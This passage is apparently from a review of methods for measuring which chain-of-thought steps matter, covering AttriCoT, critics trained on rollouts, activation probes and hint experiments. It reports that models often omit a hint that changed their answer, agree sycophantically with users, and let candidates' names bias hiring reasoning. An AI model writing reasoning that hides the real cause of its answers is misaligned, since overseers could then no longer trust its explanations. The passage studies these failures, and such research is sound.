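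Multi-digit addition is a better test because we can predict where the links should be. When a column adds to ten or more, the next column depends on the digit carried over. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) applied attention suppression to Olmo-3-7B-Instruct after each of three stages of training: imitating examples, learning from preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Dalton treated each heading, bullet point and sentence as a unit, and scored it by its largest average effect on any one later unit or on the answer.

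Units that apply a carry or break up a number scored higher after the second and third stages than after the first. Formatting and repetitions of the problem scored low at every stage. This is roughly what a valid measure should show, although scoring each unit by its largest effect favors early units because they have more later units to influence.

However, the scores were a poor guide to accuracy. The model was about as sensitive to carries after the second stage as after the third, but its accuracy had not improved comparably. Dalton points out that a large score means only that the model's predictions changed substantially, and the answer may be no less accurate.

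### AttriCoT

Wei and colleagues delete a unit and measure how probable the rest of the existing text remains. Their method, AttriCoT, describes the results with a linear equation for each unit $y_t$ of the model's output:

$$\frac{1}{|y_t|} \log P(y_t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{s} \alpha_{s,t}\, \mathbb{I}(x_s) + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, \mathbb{I}(y_\tau).$$

The left side is the average log-probability per token of unit $t$, given whatever text remains before it. The $x_s$ are the units of the question, and the $y_\tau$ are earlier units of the output. Each $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if its unit is present and 0 if not. The coefficient $\alpha_{s,t}$ is the influence of question unit $s$ on unit $t$, and $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is the influence of earlier output unit $\tau$. A negative coefficient means the earlier unit makes the later one less likely. The constant $\gamma_t$ is the predicted log-probability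 when nothing comes before unit $t$.

In a shorter version of the date example, step A is "28 days of March remain", step B is "April and May add 61", and step C is "With 20 days of June, that makes 28 + 61 + 20 = 109". The numbers in the table are invented.

| Text before the step | Log-probability of B | Log-probability of C |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Without A | −0.50 | −0.90 |
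| Without B | – | −1.10 |

Removing A lowers the log-probability of B by 0.10 and of C by 0.70. Removing B lowers the log-probability of C by 0.90. These three drops are the coefficients, so C depends strongly on both earlier steps, while B hardly depends on A. The coefficients equal the drops because AttriCoT, by default, removes one unit at a time and doesn't penalize large coefficients, so the equation fits the measurements exactly.

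The number of passes grows linearly with the number of units because one pass gives the log-probabilities of all later units. A question with $S$ units and an output with $T$ units needs $S + T$ passes, plus one over the complete text. For 144 steps, ignoring the question, 144 deletions cover all 10,296 pairs of an earlier and a later step. But each pass also gets longer, so doubling the length of a trace still roughly quadruples the compute, as it does for resampling.

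### When two steps work together

A linear model adds up the influences of separate steps, so it misses interactions between them. In the example, it predicts a log-probability of −0.20 − 0.70 − 0.90 = −1.80 for step C without A or B. Suppose the measured value is −1.20, because the sum in C is already hard to predict when either number is missing. Then no coefficients fit all four measurements. The best fit gives A an influence of 0.40 and B an influence of 0.60, which in this small case are also their Shapley values.

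Duplicate steps cause the opposite error. If two steps both give 109, removing either one may lower the answer's log-probability by 0.02, and removing both may lower it by 2. The linear model predicts that removing both lowers it by only 0.04.

Wei and colleagues also tested a version that removes pairs of units as well as single ones. This doubled the number of passes but improved the results only slightly. That is only weak evidence that interactions are rare, because the equation still has no term for them. The pairs are also chosen at random, so with 100 units there is only about a 2% chance of removing any particular pair of duplicates together.

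### Perturbation curves

Wei and colleagues use perturbation curves to check whether the influences are right. For each output unit, they rank the earlier units by influence and remove the top one, then the top two, and so on, up to 20% of them. They plot how far the output unit's log-probability falls after each removal. A good ranking puts the most influential units first, so the curve rises quickly and has a large area beneath it.

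The table gives this area, averaged over the GSM8K word problems. The two "KL" columns rank units by the change in token predictions, as in *Thought Anchors*. The prompted rankings come from asking a language model which earlier units mattered most. The rankings in the last column come from setting attention weights to zero in a single layer and estimating the effects. For both the prompted rankings and the last column, the table shows the best variant for each model.

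| Model | AttriCoT | KL, no logarithm | KL, logarithm | Prompted | Single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 231 | 196 | 183 | 136 | 107 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 217 | 182 | 169 | 154 | 111 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 139 | 123 | 116 | 62 | 66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 167 | 161 | 99 | 72 | 58 |

The paper's introduction gives the improvement over *Thought Anchors* on GSM8K as "up to 15-30%", but in the table it is 3–19% over the version without logarithms and 19–69% over the version with them. The reimplemented baseline deletes units, as AttriCoT does, instead of blocking attention. The experiment therefore compares two ways of scoring the same deletions and doesn't test whether deletion is better than blocking.

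The evaluation also favors AttriCoT. The first point on the curve is the drop in log-probability after removing the top-ranked unit, and AttriCoT's coefficients are exactly these drops, so no other ranking can do better at that point. A ranking by KL divergence can put a different unit first because it considers the whole distribution of possible tokens, not just the token the model wrote. AttriCoT's advantage is guaranteed only for the first removal, so its lead over the rest of the curve is a real finding, but the test still rewards a method for measuring log-probability. A more informative test would delete an earlier step, let the model rewrite a later one, and compare how well each method predicts the change in the later step.

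AttriCoT did 9–21% better than the KL ranking without logarithms on three of the other four datasets: MATH-500, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU exam questions) and GPQA-Diamond. On the fourth, the ZebraLogic puzzles, the two methods were nearly tied, and the KL ranking was slightly ahead for Qwen3-8B.

The matrices also show that a step's influence usually falls quickly over the next few steps and then levels off into a long tail. The question's relative influence is highest at the start of a trace, then falls, and rises again in the middle or later part. Wei and colleagues interpret this rise as the model checking its answer against the question. Part of it may come from the calculation, which divides the average influence of the question's units by the average over all earlier units. As the trace grows, the second average includes more distant steps with little influence, so the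 ratio can rise even if the question's own influence stays the same.

### Graphs drawn from the text

A dependency graph has a point for each step and an arrow from each step to the later ones that use it. The simplest way to get one is to ask a language model. *DAG-Math* (2025) prompts a model to list the smallest set of earlier steps that each step directly requires. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* also gives each arrow a strength and a type, such as inference or repetition, and tests whether the shape of the graph predicts the quality of the reasoning.

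These graphs describe how the steps relate in the text, but the model that wrote it may have used them differently. The instructions for drawing a graph can also partly determine what it shows. Bogdan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label their sentences, list the dependencies between them, and make sure that a path led from earlier sentences to the final answer. A graph made this way will look connected even if the model that wrote the reasoning ignored most of it.

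Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compared such graphs with the model's behavior. For each step, a language model picks a smallest set of earlier steps from which the step follows. The researchers then compare the reasoning model's predictions for the step in three contexts: after the question alone, after the question and the supporting steps, and after the question and all earlier steps. Suppose the step's log-probability in these contexts is −2.0, −0.6 and −0.3. The supporting steps then account for 1.4 of the total gain of 1.7, and the remaining steps add 0.3, or 18%. (The actual measure uses KL divergences but divides the total in the same way.)

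Most of what Qwen3-30B drew from its earlier steps came from supporting steps, which are those the text logically needs. The share from outside these steps was 18% on MATH, 20% on the Omni-MATH-2 problems and 26% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions need several steps of reasoning. For the final answer alone, it was 3–5%. These shares are low partly because of the order of the calculation, which counts information found both in a supporting step and elsewhere as support.

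Liu and colleagues call the remaining share "unfaithfulness", which is too strong a term. Earlier steps also set the notation and style, which makes later wording easier to predict without hiding any reason for it. If two steps both give 109, the smallest set that supports the answer contains only one of them, so any use of the other also counts as unfaithful.

They also measured what share of the model's dependence on earlier text belonged to steps with no path to the answer in the graph. For Qwen3-30B, this share was between 31% and 55%, depending on the dataset. When they removed such steps and had the models answer again, accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. A step can therefore depend strongly on an earlier one even if neither has much effect on whether the answer is right.

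## Can a step's importance be read from its text or from the model's activations?

In Du and colleagues' example geometry trace, two steps suggest that the model may have made an error. Step 220 reads, "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup. Let me check again." Step 305 reads, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." Step 220 has no effect on the chance of reaching the trace's final answer, but step 305 uncovers the sign error mentioned earlier and raises that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

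The text gives some reason to think step 305 is the more important of the two steps, though Du and colleagues say they look equally important from the text alone. Step 305 suggests a specific error, and a reader who worked through the geometry could confirm that point A was in the wrong place. But the step's importance also depends on how likely the model was to find the error without it, and the trace doesn't show that.

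Rollouts can measure a step's importance, but the resampling that Bogdan and colleagues use takes tens of millions of tokens for a single trace. A language model that rereads the whole trace once for each sentence would process about a fiftieth of that, plus the tokens it generates. A probe needs almost no extra computation, because it reads activations that the model computes anyway. If either method were reliable, researchers could score traces as the model writes them, or at least choose which steps to test with rollouts.

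### Scoring a predictor when few steps matter

Only 1.8% of the steps in Du and colleagues' main test set are consequential, meaning they change the chance of the trace's final answer by more than 0.1. A predictor that labeled every step inconsequential would be right 98.2% of the time, so accuracy doesn't measure how well a predictor finds the consequential ones. The predictor therefore ranks the steps, and its score depends on how many consequential ones it puts near the top.

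Suppose that 18 of 1,000 steps are consequential and a researcher has time to check the top 0.5%, which is five steps. If three of the five are consequential, the precision is 0.6, although the researcher has missed the other 15. The area under the precision-recall curve covers every possible cutoff. The usual way to estimate it is

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} P(r_j),$$

where $m$ is the number of consequential steps, $r_j$ is the rank of the $j$-th one, and $P(r)$ is the precision among the top $r$ steps. If a trace has two consequential steps and the predictor ranks them first and fourth, the precisions are 1 and 0.5, and the area is 0.75. A random ranking scores about as high as the share of consequential steps, here 0.018.

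Even a perfect predictor wouldn't score 1, because the labels are estimated from a limited number of rollouts and contain errors. Du and colleagues therefore calculate a noise ceiling. They split the rollouts from each prefix in half, estimate the advantages from one half, and score these estimates as if they were predictions. The labels come from the other half for the conservative ceiling and from all the rollouts, including those used for the estimates, for the optimistic one.

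The conservative ceiling is about 0.6, but predictors can exceed it. The predictions used to calculate it are also noisy, since each rests on only half of the rollouts, and a predictor without that noise could do better. On traces from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 that ended in a wrong answer, the best predictors had a precision of 0.63–0.64 among their top 0.5% of steps, above a conservative ceiling of 0.57. The distance to the ceiling may therefore understate how much predictors can still improve.

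### Judges that only read

Du and colleagues first tested judges that had not been trained for the task. These were four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, which could reason before answering. Each saw the question, the correct answer, the whole trace and the step to be rated. Knowing how the trace ended gave them an advantage over anyone monitoring a trace in progress. But the prompt didn't mark where the step occurred, so a judge couldn't tell two identically worded steps apart.

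Larger judges did better when asked to rate a step's advantage directly. The smallest scored 0.021, barely above chance, and Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.065. The best score was still about a ninth of the ceiling. On AMC 23, a competition whose problems Du and colleagues kept out of all training, it was a sixth of the ceiling.

When the judges instead estimated the probability of the final answer after every step, and the researchers subtracted neighboring estimates, judges of all sizes did no better than chance. One likely reason is that each difference includes the errors of both estimates. The same problem arises when researchers compare rollouts from one prefix with those from the next.

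### Critics trained on rollouts

Training improved scores much more than model size did. Du and colleagues added a small output layer to each of the four models and trained the resulting critics on 80% of the data from five mathematics datasets to predict the value of each prefix. They then subtracted neighboring predictions to get the advantages. On held-out data from the same datasets, the critics scored 0.28–0.30 on traces that ended in a wrong answer, about half the conservative ceiling. On traces that ended in the right answer, they scored only 0.065–0.10, or 10–20% of the ceiling.

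The difference is just as clear among the steps that the critics ranked highest. The table gives the precision among the top 0.5%.

| Final answer | Test problems | Critics | Conservative ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Same five datasets | 0.55–0.60 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Wrong | AMC 23 | 0.55–0.72 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Right | Same five datasets | 0.08–0.16 | 0.72 |
| Right | AMC 23 | 0.18–0.29 | 0.56 |

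For wrong answers, a critic could help choose which steps to test with rollouts. But if about 2% of steps are consequential, the critic's top 0.5% of steps can include at most a quarter of them, and at the precision in the table it includes about a seventh. Widening the selection to 2% of steps lowered precision to about half the ceiling.

Traces written in thinking mode, which are of most interest today, were harder still. They had even fewer consequential steps, and critics scored 0.037–0.066 against a ceiling of about 0.3.

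### Why wrong answers are easier

Du and colleagues offer several explanations for the difference. One is that traces with wrong answers often contain a consequential statement of that answer, which a critic can easily recognize, especially since its input includes the correct answer. Mistakes may also be easier to spot than the idea that made a solution work. Or the text of a successful trace may contain little usable information about which steps matter.

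Their results for advantage based on correctness support the explanation based on final statements. Suppose that 30% of rollouts end in the wrong answer 84 and 5% in the right answer, and the model then writes "So the answer is 84". The chance of 84 rises by about 0.7, so the step is consequential for the answer the model gave. But the chance of a right answer falls by only 0.05, too little for the step to count as consequential for correctness. If such statements explain why critics do better on traces with wrong answers, that lead should shrink when advantage refers to correctness. It did shrink, and relative to chance, critics did at least as well on traces with right answers as on those with wrong ones. Removing the statements and scoring the critics again would be a more direct test.

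The evidence that the text itself lacks the information is weaker. Du and colleagues point out that critics based on larger models hardly did better, as one would expect if there were little left to find. But all the critics learned from the same data, which contain at most about 2,400 consequential steps, and a larger model can't make up for missing examples. When advantage was defined in terms of correctness, the score rose with model size, from 0.028 to 0.092. The experiments show that these critics couldn't find the information, but more training data might change that.

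### Probes that predict which steps can go

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues trained probes to predict from activations whether a step belongs to the core, the small set of steps that suffices for the correct answer. Scalena and colleagues' probes instead detect whether the answer is settled. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues labeled steps in the core as important and steps that the search discarded in its first stage as removable. They left out the steps that the search removed later, which they considered to be of intermediate importance. On average, this excluded between 40% and 53% of the steps in the part of the trace they studied.

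For each remaining step, they averaged the activations over its tokens at every layer, then trained a small neural network (a probe) on these averages to tell the two kinds of step apart. The data contained equal numbers of each kind, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent. For "step alone", the model processed the step without the question or any earlier reasoning. The "random order" labels come from the search that tried removals in random order.

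| Model | HARP, full context | HARP, step alone | HARP, random order | MATH-500, full context | MATH-500, step alone | MATH-500, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.0 | 68.9 | 82.6 | 83.8 | 75.6 | 80.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80.6 | 56.7 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 57.6 | 78.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 82.5 | 57.3 | 81.4 | 83.5 | 60.3 | 77.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 82.5 | 72.7 | 79.6 | 80.5 | 61.5 | 74.9 |
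| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 81.6 | 70.5 | 80.9 | 82.8 | 72.3 | 77.1 |

The random-order labels are a check for circularity. The original labels depend partly on gradients, which also come from inside the model, so a probe might have learned to reproduce the gradients without learning which steps can be removed. Accuracy stayed similar with labels that don't use gradients and fell to 50% when the researchers assigned labels at random, so the labels' predictability doesn't come from the gradients.

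This control also helps answer the earlier question of whether different orders of removal leave different steps. A probe has no access to the random order the search used, so if chance decided most of the labels, no probe could predict them 75–83% of the time. The random search also has no first stage, so its labels presumably cover the borderline steps too. If so, leaving those steps out of the main experiment can't explain much of the high accuracy.

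Removing the context lowered accuracy by 8 to 25 points, a wider range than the 10–20 points given in the paper's text. This makes sense because "that makes 109" may be essential the first time and redundant the second, and you can't tell which from the sentence alone. The probe also gets no information from after the step, since a language model's activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones. So the probe can often predict that a step will be needed before the model has written the steps that need it.

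The way the data was split may also have inflated the accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues describe dividing individual steps, rather than whole traces, into training and test sets, which would put steps from the same trace in both. The share of removable steps varies widely between traces, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B on HARP. A probe that recognizes the problem could therefore do better than chance by learning that most steps in that trace are removable. Activations with full context contain much more information about the problem than the step alone, so the overlap would also exaggerate the benefit of context. Keeping all steps of a trace in the same set would prevent this. Nikankin and colleagues also report the best test accuracy over 30 rounds of training, which adds a smaller upward bias.

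### Do the activations contain more than the text?

A language model that only read the text did much worse than the probes. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted 1,500 steps per model and dataset into the same two groups and was right at most 60% of the time, even when it saw the whole trace. But Gemini was told to judge whether the remaining steps would still have logical support, whereas the labels were based on whether the reasoning model could still reach the answer. In one trace, the calculation that the numbers from 0 to 26 add up to 351 is labeled removable, presumably because the model could do it again. A judge looking for logical support might reasonably call it essential.

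Gemini also had no labeled examples to learn from. Classifiers trained on the text did better than Gemini but worse than the probes. The best classifier used ModernBERT, a language model built for classifying text, and improved when given the context.

The paper concludes that activations contain more information about importance than the text does. This can't be literally true, because the text so far determines the activations once the weights are fixed, so anyone who can run the model can recover from the text whatever the probe reads. The experiment does show that a reasoning model's activations contain this information in a form that a small classifier can use.

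In the cross-model tests, one model read a trace that another had written. A probe on the reader's activations predicted the labels about as well as a probe on the writer's, although the reader had only the text. The critics in Du and colleagues' paper are similar, since each is a language model that reads a trace and passes its activations to a small trained layer. One critic was built from Qwen3-1.7B, the model that wrote the traces, and it did about as well on held-out data as the others. Both papers trained classifiers on what a language model computes from text, though they seem to disagree about whether text reveals importance.

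A probe trained on one model doesn't work directly on another. Nikankin and colleagues learned a linear map from one model's activations to another's and applied the second model's probe to the result. Accuracy fell to 50–70% and was highest between models in the R1-Distill-Qwen family. Either the models represent importance differently or the map loses the relevant details. According to the abstract on the ICML conference page for *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, the representation "generalizes across models", but the results support only the narrower claim that different models contain enough information to predict the same labels.

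### Advantage and removability

The labels behind the 80% accuracy and the score of 0.1 record different properties, so these results don't show that activations can predict a step's importance and text can't. Step 1 of the date example, "I'll count month by month", had an advantage of 0.15 in the earlier version with rollouts, but it is removable because the model no longer needs it once steps 2 to 4 are written. A long multiplication that the model always gets right has zero advantage but may well be part of the core.

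A probe's precision also depends on how many steps count as important. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 80% of important steps and 80% of unimportant ones. If a quarter of all steps are important, roughly the size of the core, 57% of the steps it flags will be important. If only 1.8% are important, as with consequential steps, it will flag 211 of 1,000 steps and only 14 of those will be important, a precision of 7%.

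Still, removability may really be easier to predict than advantage. Nikankin and colleagues used only traces with correct answers, where the critics did worst. Whether a step can be removed depends largely on how its content fits into the written argument. Advantage also depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which a reader has to guess.

Probes can be trained on labels from rollouts. Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026) used more than 200,000 rollouts to find "sycophantic anchors", sentences that commit a model to agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion. In four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, linear probes detected these sentences with a balanced accuracy of 74–85%, where chance is 50%. The probes did better than classifiers that saw only the text, at least for sentences that committed the model strongly. This suggests that probes can predict effects measured with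 rollouts, though agreeing with a user is a more specific outcome than reaching a particular answer to a mathematics problem.

*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, presented at ICML 2026, trained probes to predict a step's resampling importance, so that researchers could avoid running hundreds of rollouts per prompt. Its abstract reports "reliable accuracy" but gives no figure and names no models, so the result is hard to compare with the others.

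### Can the model use what a probe can read?

According to the same abstract, importance scores reflect "genuine properties of the model's computation" and not artifacts of the measurement, because probes can predict the scores from activations. This doesn't follow, since a probe could also predict scores that aren't valid. Suppose a faulty measure gave high scores to every sentence in the last third of a trace. Activations usually contain information about position, so a probe could learn to predict these scores too.

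The probes' success also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes on a network with random weights too, and these did worse than the normal probes but better than chance. An untrained network can't be using a notion of importance to reason. The cross-model results support the same conclusion, because the activations of a model that only reads a finished trace can't have influenced how another model wrote it. The claim that "Reasoning models *know* what's important" is therefore stronger than the probe results support.

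To show that a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and measure the effect. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, do this for the content of a chain of thought. They copy activations from a run with reasoning into a run in which the model answers the same question immediately, then measure the change in accuracy. To test whether a model uses information about a step's importance, researchers would alter what the probe reads at that step and check whether the model then relies on the step more or less.

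Nikankin and colleagues didn't find such an effect. When they replaced a step's activations with their average across ten unrelated contexts, the answer rarely changed. But deleting the step rarely changed the answer either, so the test was unlikely to detect an effect. They also translated a linear probe's weights into the words those weights promote, and the words made no sense. The steering experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes closer to showing an effect, because adding their vector to a correct check sometimes made a model's answer depend on a check that hadn't affected it before. But they derived that vector from the True-Thinking Score, and nobody has shown that it matches what these probes detect.

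## Can a step matter and still hide the real cause?

The earlier example, in which the model never mentions the professor who favors B, comes from a standard experiment. Researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint toward one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its trace mentions the hint.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) started this line of work. In one version of the test, the prompt contained solved examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for the new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the traces argued for the wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the pattern. The same paper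 reports that in a later test on reasoning models, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in the prompt about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Zaman and Srivastava repeated the experiment with three kinds of hint: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, and black squares beside the suggested option. In three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at least 80% of the traces that switched to the hinted answer did not mention the hint. Nearly all omitted it when the hint was in the metadata or marked by squares. Two larger models omitted the hint somewhat less often on one dataset, where the share of such traces without it fell as low as 65%.

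These omissions are a problem for attribution because each step in such a trace may still affect the answer. A researcher could rank all the steps correctly and not learn that the model would have answered differently without the professor.

### Resampling with the hint in place

Resampling doesn't reveal the hint's influence either, because the hint stays in the prompt, as the emails did in the blackmail study. It therefore affects the replacement sentence as well as the original. The comparison shows what the original sentence adds when the hint is already in the prompt.

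Du and colleagues ran such a test on 100 posts from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The community had clearly voted that the author of each post was in the wrong. The hint was a sentence saying that an expert thought otherwise. Qwen3-1.7B, in thinking mode, wrote two traces for each post, one with the hint and one without, and the researchers sampled 50 rollouts at every sentence.

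| | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that clear the author | 37% | 95% |
| Traces with at least one consequential step | 58% | 15% |
| Share of steps that are consequential | 5.0% | 1.4% |

The traces were about equally long, averaging 19 and 16 sentences. The number of consequential steps also fell on posts where the model had already cleared the author without the hint, so the drop doesn't depend on the answer changing.

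Most of this follows from how advantages add up. If the hint raises the starting chance of the trace's answer to 0.97, the steps' advantages can total at most 0.03, however much reasoning the steps contain.

One of the traces written with the hint is about a man who insulted a colleague to stop her advances. The trace discusses his intentions and a friend's advice, and wrongly expands the forum's abbreviation for "not the asshole" as "Never Too Agile". Near the end, it cites the expert's opinion as a reason to choose B. That hint probably decided the answer, but the sentence that mentions it has almost no advantage because the chance of B was close to 1 from the start. Ranking the steps by advantage would therefore put the most informative sentence in the trace near the bottom.

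### Moving a trace to a question without the hint

Macar and colleagues took the hint away instead. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B questions from MMLU 100 times each with and without a professor's suggestion of a wrong answer. They kept 40 questions on which the suggestion made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they picked by hand one trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then tested every sentence of these traces:

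1. Cut the trace just after the sentence.
2. Paste the part before the cut under the same question without the hint.
3. Let the model continue 100 times, and count how often it gives the hinted answer.

The model that continues the trace isn't given the hint, so the hint can affect it only through the pasted text. In most traces, the hinted answer gradually became more likely. It didn't become much more common right after any one sentence, as it should have if that sentence had caused the whole bias. The model also didn't backtrack, as it should have if the hint had led to obviously bad reasoning.

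Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. At each point the model makes choices, such as which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to reconsider, and the hint makes some choices slightly more likely. The word "Wait", for instance, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. Tests that delete or replace steps can't find this influence directly, because a doubt the model never wrote down is not in the trace.

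There may be no single step to blame for a wrong answer. Suppose the probability of the hinted answer starts at 20% and rises by one percentage point with each of 60 sentences, to 80%. Removing any one sentence would leave it near 79%. By the formula given earlier, reliably detecting a one-point change takes about 39,000 rollouts with the sentence and as many without it. Under the 10-point threshold that Du and colleagues use, none of the sentences would count as consequential, although together they quadruple the chance of the wrong answer.

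But the gradual rise is weaker evidence about hints than it seems. Macar and colleagues selected traces that ended in the hinted answer, so the chance of that answer had to approach 100% by the time the text stated it, even if the model would have made the same mistake without the hint. The thinking model in Du and colleagues' mathematics experiments also reached most of its wrong answers gradually, and it received no hints. A better comparison would use traces for the same 40 questions that reached the same wrong answer without the hint. Macar and colleagues had already run each question 100 times without the hint, so they probably had some of these traces. If the chance of the wrong answer rises equally slowly in them, the gradual rise is typical of this model's mistakes, with or without a hint.

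The experiment does show that the text alone can lead a model to the hinted answer when the hint is removed. The same trace could therefore seem to have little effect in one test and a large effect in another. With the hint in the prompt, the probability of B might be near 100% before the first sentence, so the steps could barely raise it. Without the hint, the same sentences might raise it from 20% to 90%.

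### Names on a résumé

A hint that states an answer is an artificial case. Macar and colleagues also studied hiring decisions, where the unmentioned influence is a candidate's name. They asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview applicants for a mid-level IT job, using résumés and names from earlier research on bias. Each résumé had four versions that differed only in the name, which was typical of a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman or a White man. They analyzed eight prompts on which the model's decision varied, and it answered "yes" 46% of the time on average.

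They sampled 500 traces for each résumé and name, and one rollout from every sentence, instead of many rollouts from a few traces. They replaced names and pronouns with neutral words, then grouped similar sentences into clusters. A cluster's effect is the average advantage of its sentences, with "yes" as the outcome.

One rollout provides very little information about one sentence, but the average over hundreds of similar sentences can be informative. The table shows some of the effects in percentage points, with a range for clusters that appeared for several résumés.

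| What the sentence says | Change in the chance of an interview |
|---|---|
| The question is only whether to interview him | +1.2 to +7.5 |
| He may be overqualified | +1.0 to +1.3 |
| The candidate's name | −2.6 to +1.5 |
| He may be too senior | −2.7 |
| He speaks English and Spanish | −5.9 |

The first row is the most convincing, because the effect has the same sign for at least six résumés. It also makes sense, since the model is writing that an interview is not yet a job offer. Effects of one or two points could easily be chance, because a cluster that occurs 1,000 times has a standard error of about 2.2 points when each estimate uses single rollouts. The paper says that describing a candidate as overqualified strongly encouraged a "no", but its tables list such sentences among the most positive for three résumés.

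The name affected which of these sentences the model wrote. Sentences that helped a candidate appeared somewhat more often for Black women than for White men, which matches the bias earlier research had found in the decisions. The correlation was only 0.25, but the mechanism is plausible. Each sentence can be true of the résumé and have a real effect on the decision, while the name influences which true statements the model makes. A reader would find nothing wrong in any single trace, because the difference shows up only across hundreds of traces for the same résumé under different names.

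Macar and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much of the name's effect passes through the sentences, and got an average of 77.5%. This figure may be too high. They note that a sentence like "Therefore, the answer is no" goes with a "no" 99% of the time but has hardly any effect of its own, because the earlier text has already determined the answer. They don't say whether they excluded clusters of such sentences from the regression. If they didn't, the regression will attribute effects to sentences that only state the result. The estimate was also statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

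### What an explanation has to include

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace explains an answer only if it meets four requirements. Its steps must be causally relevant, meaning that negating one would change the conclusion. The conclusion must depend on those steps rather than on a factor they hide. The trace must be complete, meaning it discloses every critical cause. It must also be sound by the standards of its field, such as logic or law. If a professor influenced the trace but the trace doesn't mention them, its steps can still be causally relevant, but it isn't complete.

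Zaman and Srivastava reply that researchers are confusing unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation is spread over many components, so any summary of it in sentences has to leave things out. In their view, a trace that omits the hint can still accurately describe the reasoning it includes.

This is a fair objection to calling such traces false, but a weaker defense of using them as explanations. Barez and colleagues ask only for the important causes, not every internal computation, and hint experiments include only cases in which the hint changed the answer. A summary that omits the one factor known to have changed the answer leaves out too much to explain why the model answered as it did.

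Zaman and Srivastava support their position with two other tests. They replaced each trace that omitted the hint with "...", and the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in up to 72% for the larger models. They also had the models unlearn single steps. Unlearning some step changed the answer in at least half of the Llama-3.2-3B traces they could test this way. They count these traces as faithful. But both tests measure whether the content of a trace contributes to the answer, which an invented argument can also do.

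### Would the model mention the hint if it wrote more traces?

If models leave the hint out only for brevity, Zaman and Srivastava reason, they should mention it in some other attempt. They sampled 128 traces per question and computed the chance that at least one of $k$ traces mentions the hint:

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

where $n$ is the number of traces that gave the hinted answer and $c$ the number of those that mention the hint. They then averaged over questions. For the professor's hint, gemma-3-4b reached nearly 0.9 with 16 traces, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. For the metadata and the black squares, more traces made little difference in these small models.

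If each trace has a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 traces will include at least one mention about 89% of the time. A value of 0.9 can therefore leave someone who reads one trace with an 87% chance of not seeing a mention. The formula's value can't fall as $k$ grows, and it rises whenever some traces mention the hint, so it would rise steadily even if mentions occurred at random. Zaman and Srivastava take this rise as evidence against random mentions. The flat results for the other hints mean that those models almost never mentioned them. The kinds of hint do differ, perhaps because models treat a person's opinion as something to respond to, but this doesn't show that the traces that don't mention the hint are shortened versions of those that do.

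The measurement is also unreliable. A language model judged whether each trace mentioned the hint, and it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. But only 36% of the traces it flagged contained a mention, and it flagged only 31% of the traces that contained one. If these figures come from one sample, the judge wrongly flagged about 11% of the traces without a mention. At that rate, if its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one of 16 such traces 83% of the time. The flat curves for the other hints suggest that it made fewer mistakes there, so it is hard to estimate how much its errors affected the professor's curve. Zaman and Srivastava reran their other two tests on traces without any of the hint's words, and their findings held, but this check didn't cover the repeated sampling.

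### How much of the hint's effect passes through the text?

Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can reach the answer. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, $c$ the trace written without it and $c_h$ the trace written with it but not mentioning it. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the two effects are

$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c),$$

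averaged over questions. Suppose that the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with neither change, 0.25 when only the question contains the hint, and 0.60 when only the trace is swapped. The direct effect is then 0.15 and the indirect effect 0.50. The second comparison is the transplant experiment with a single cut at the end and an immediate answer.

With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, though the direct effect was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller. Most of the effect was direct with the metadata hint, which gives the answer, but passed through the trace with the black squares. Qwen3-32B was an exception, since the traces it wrote after seeing the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

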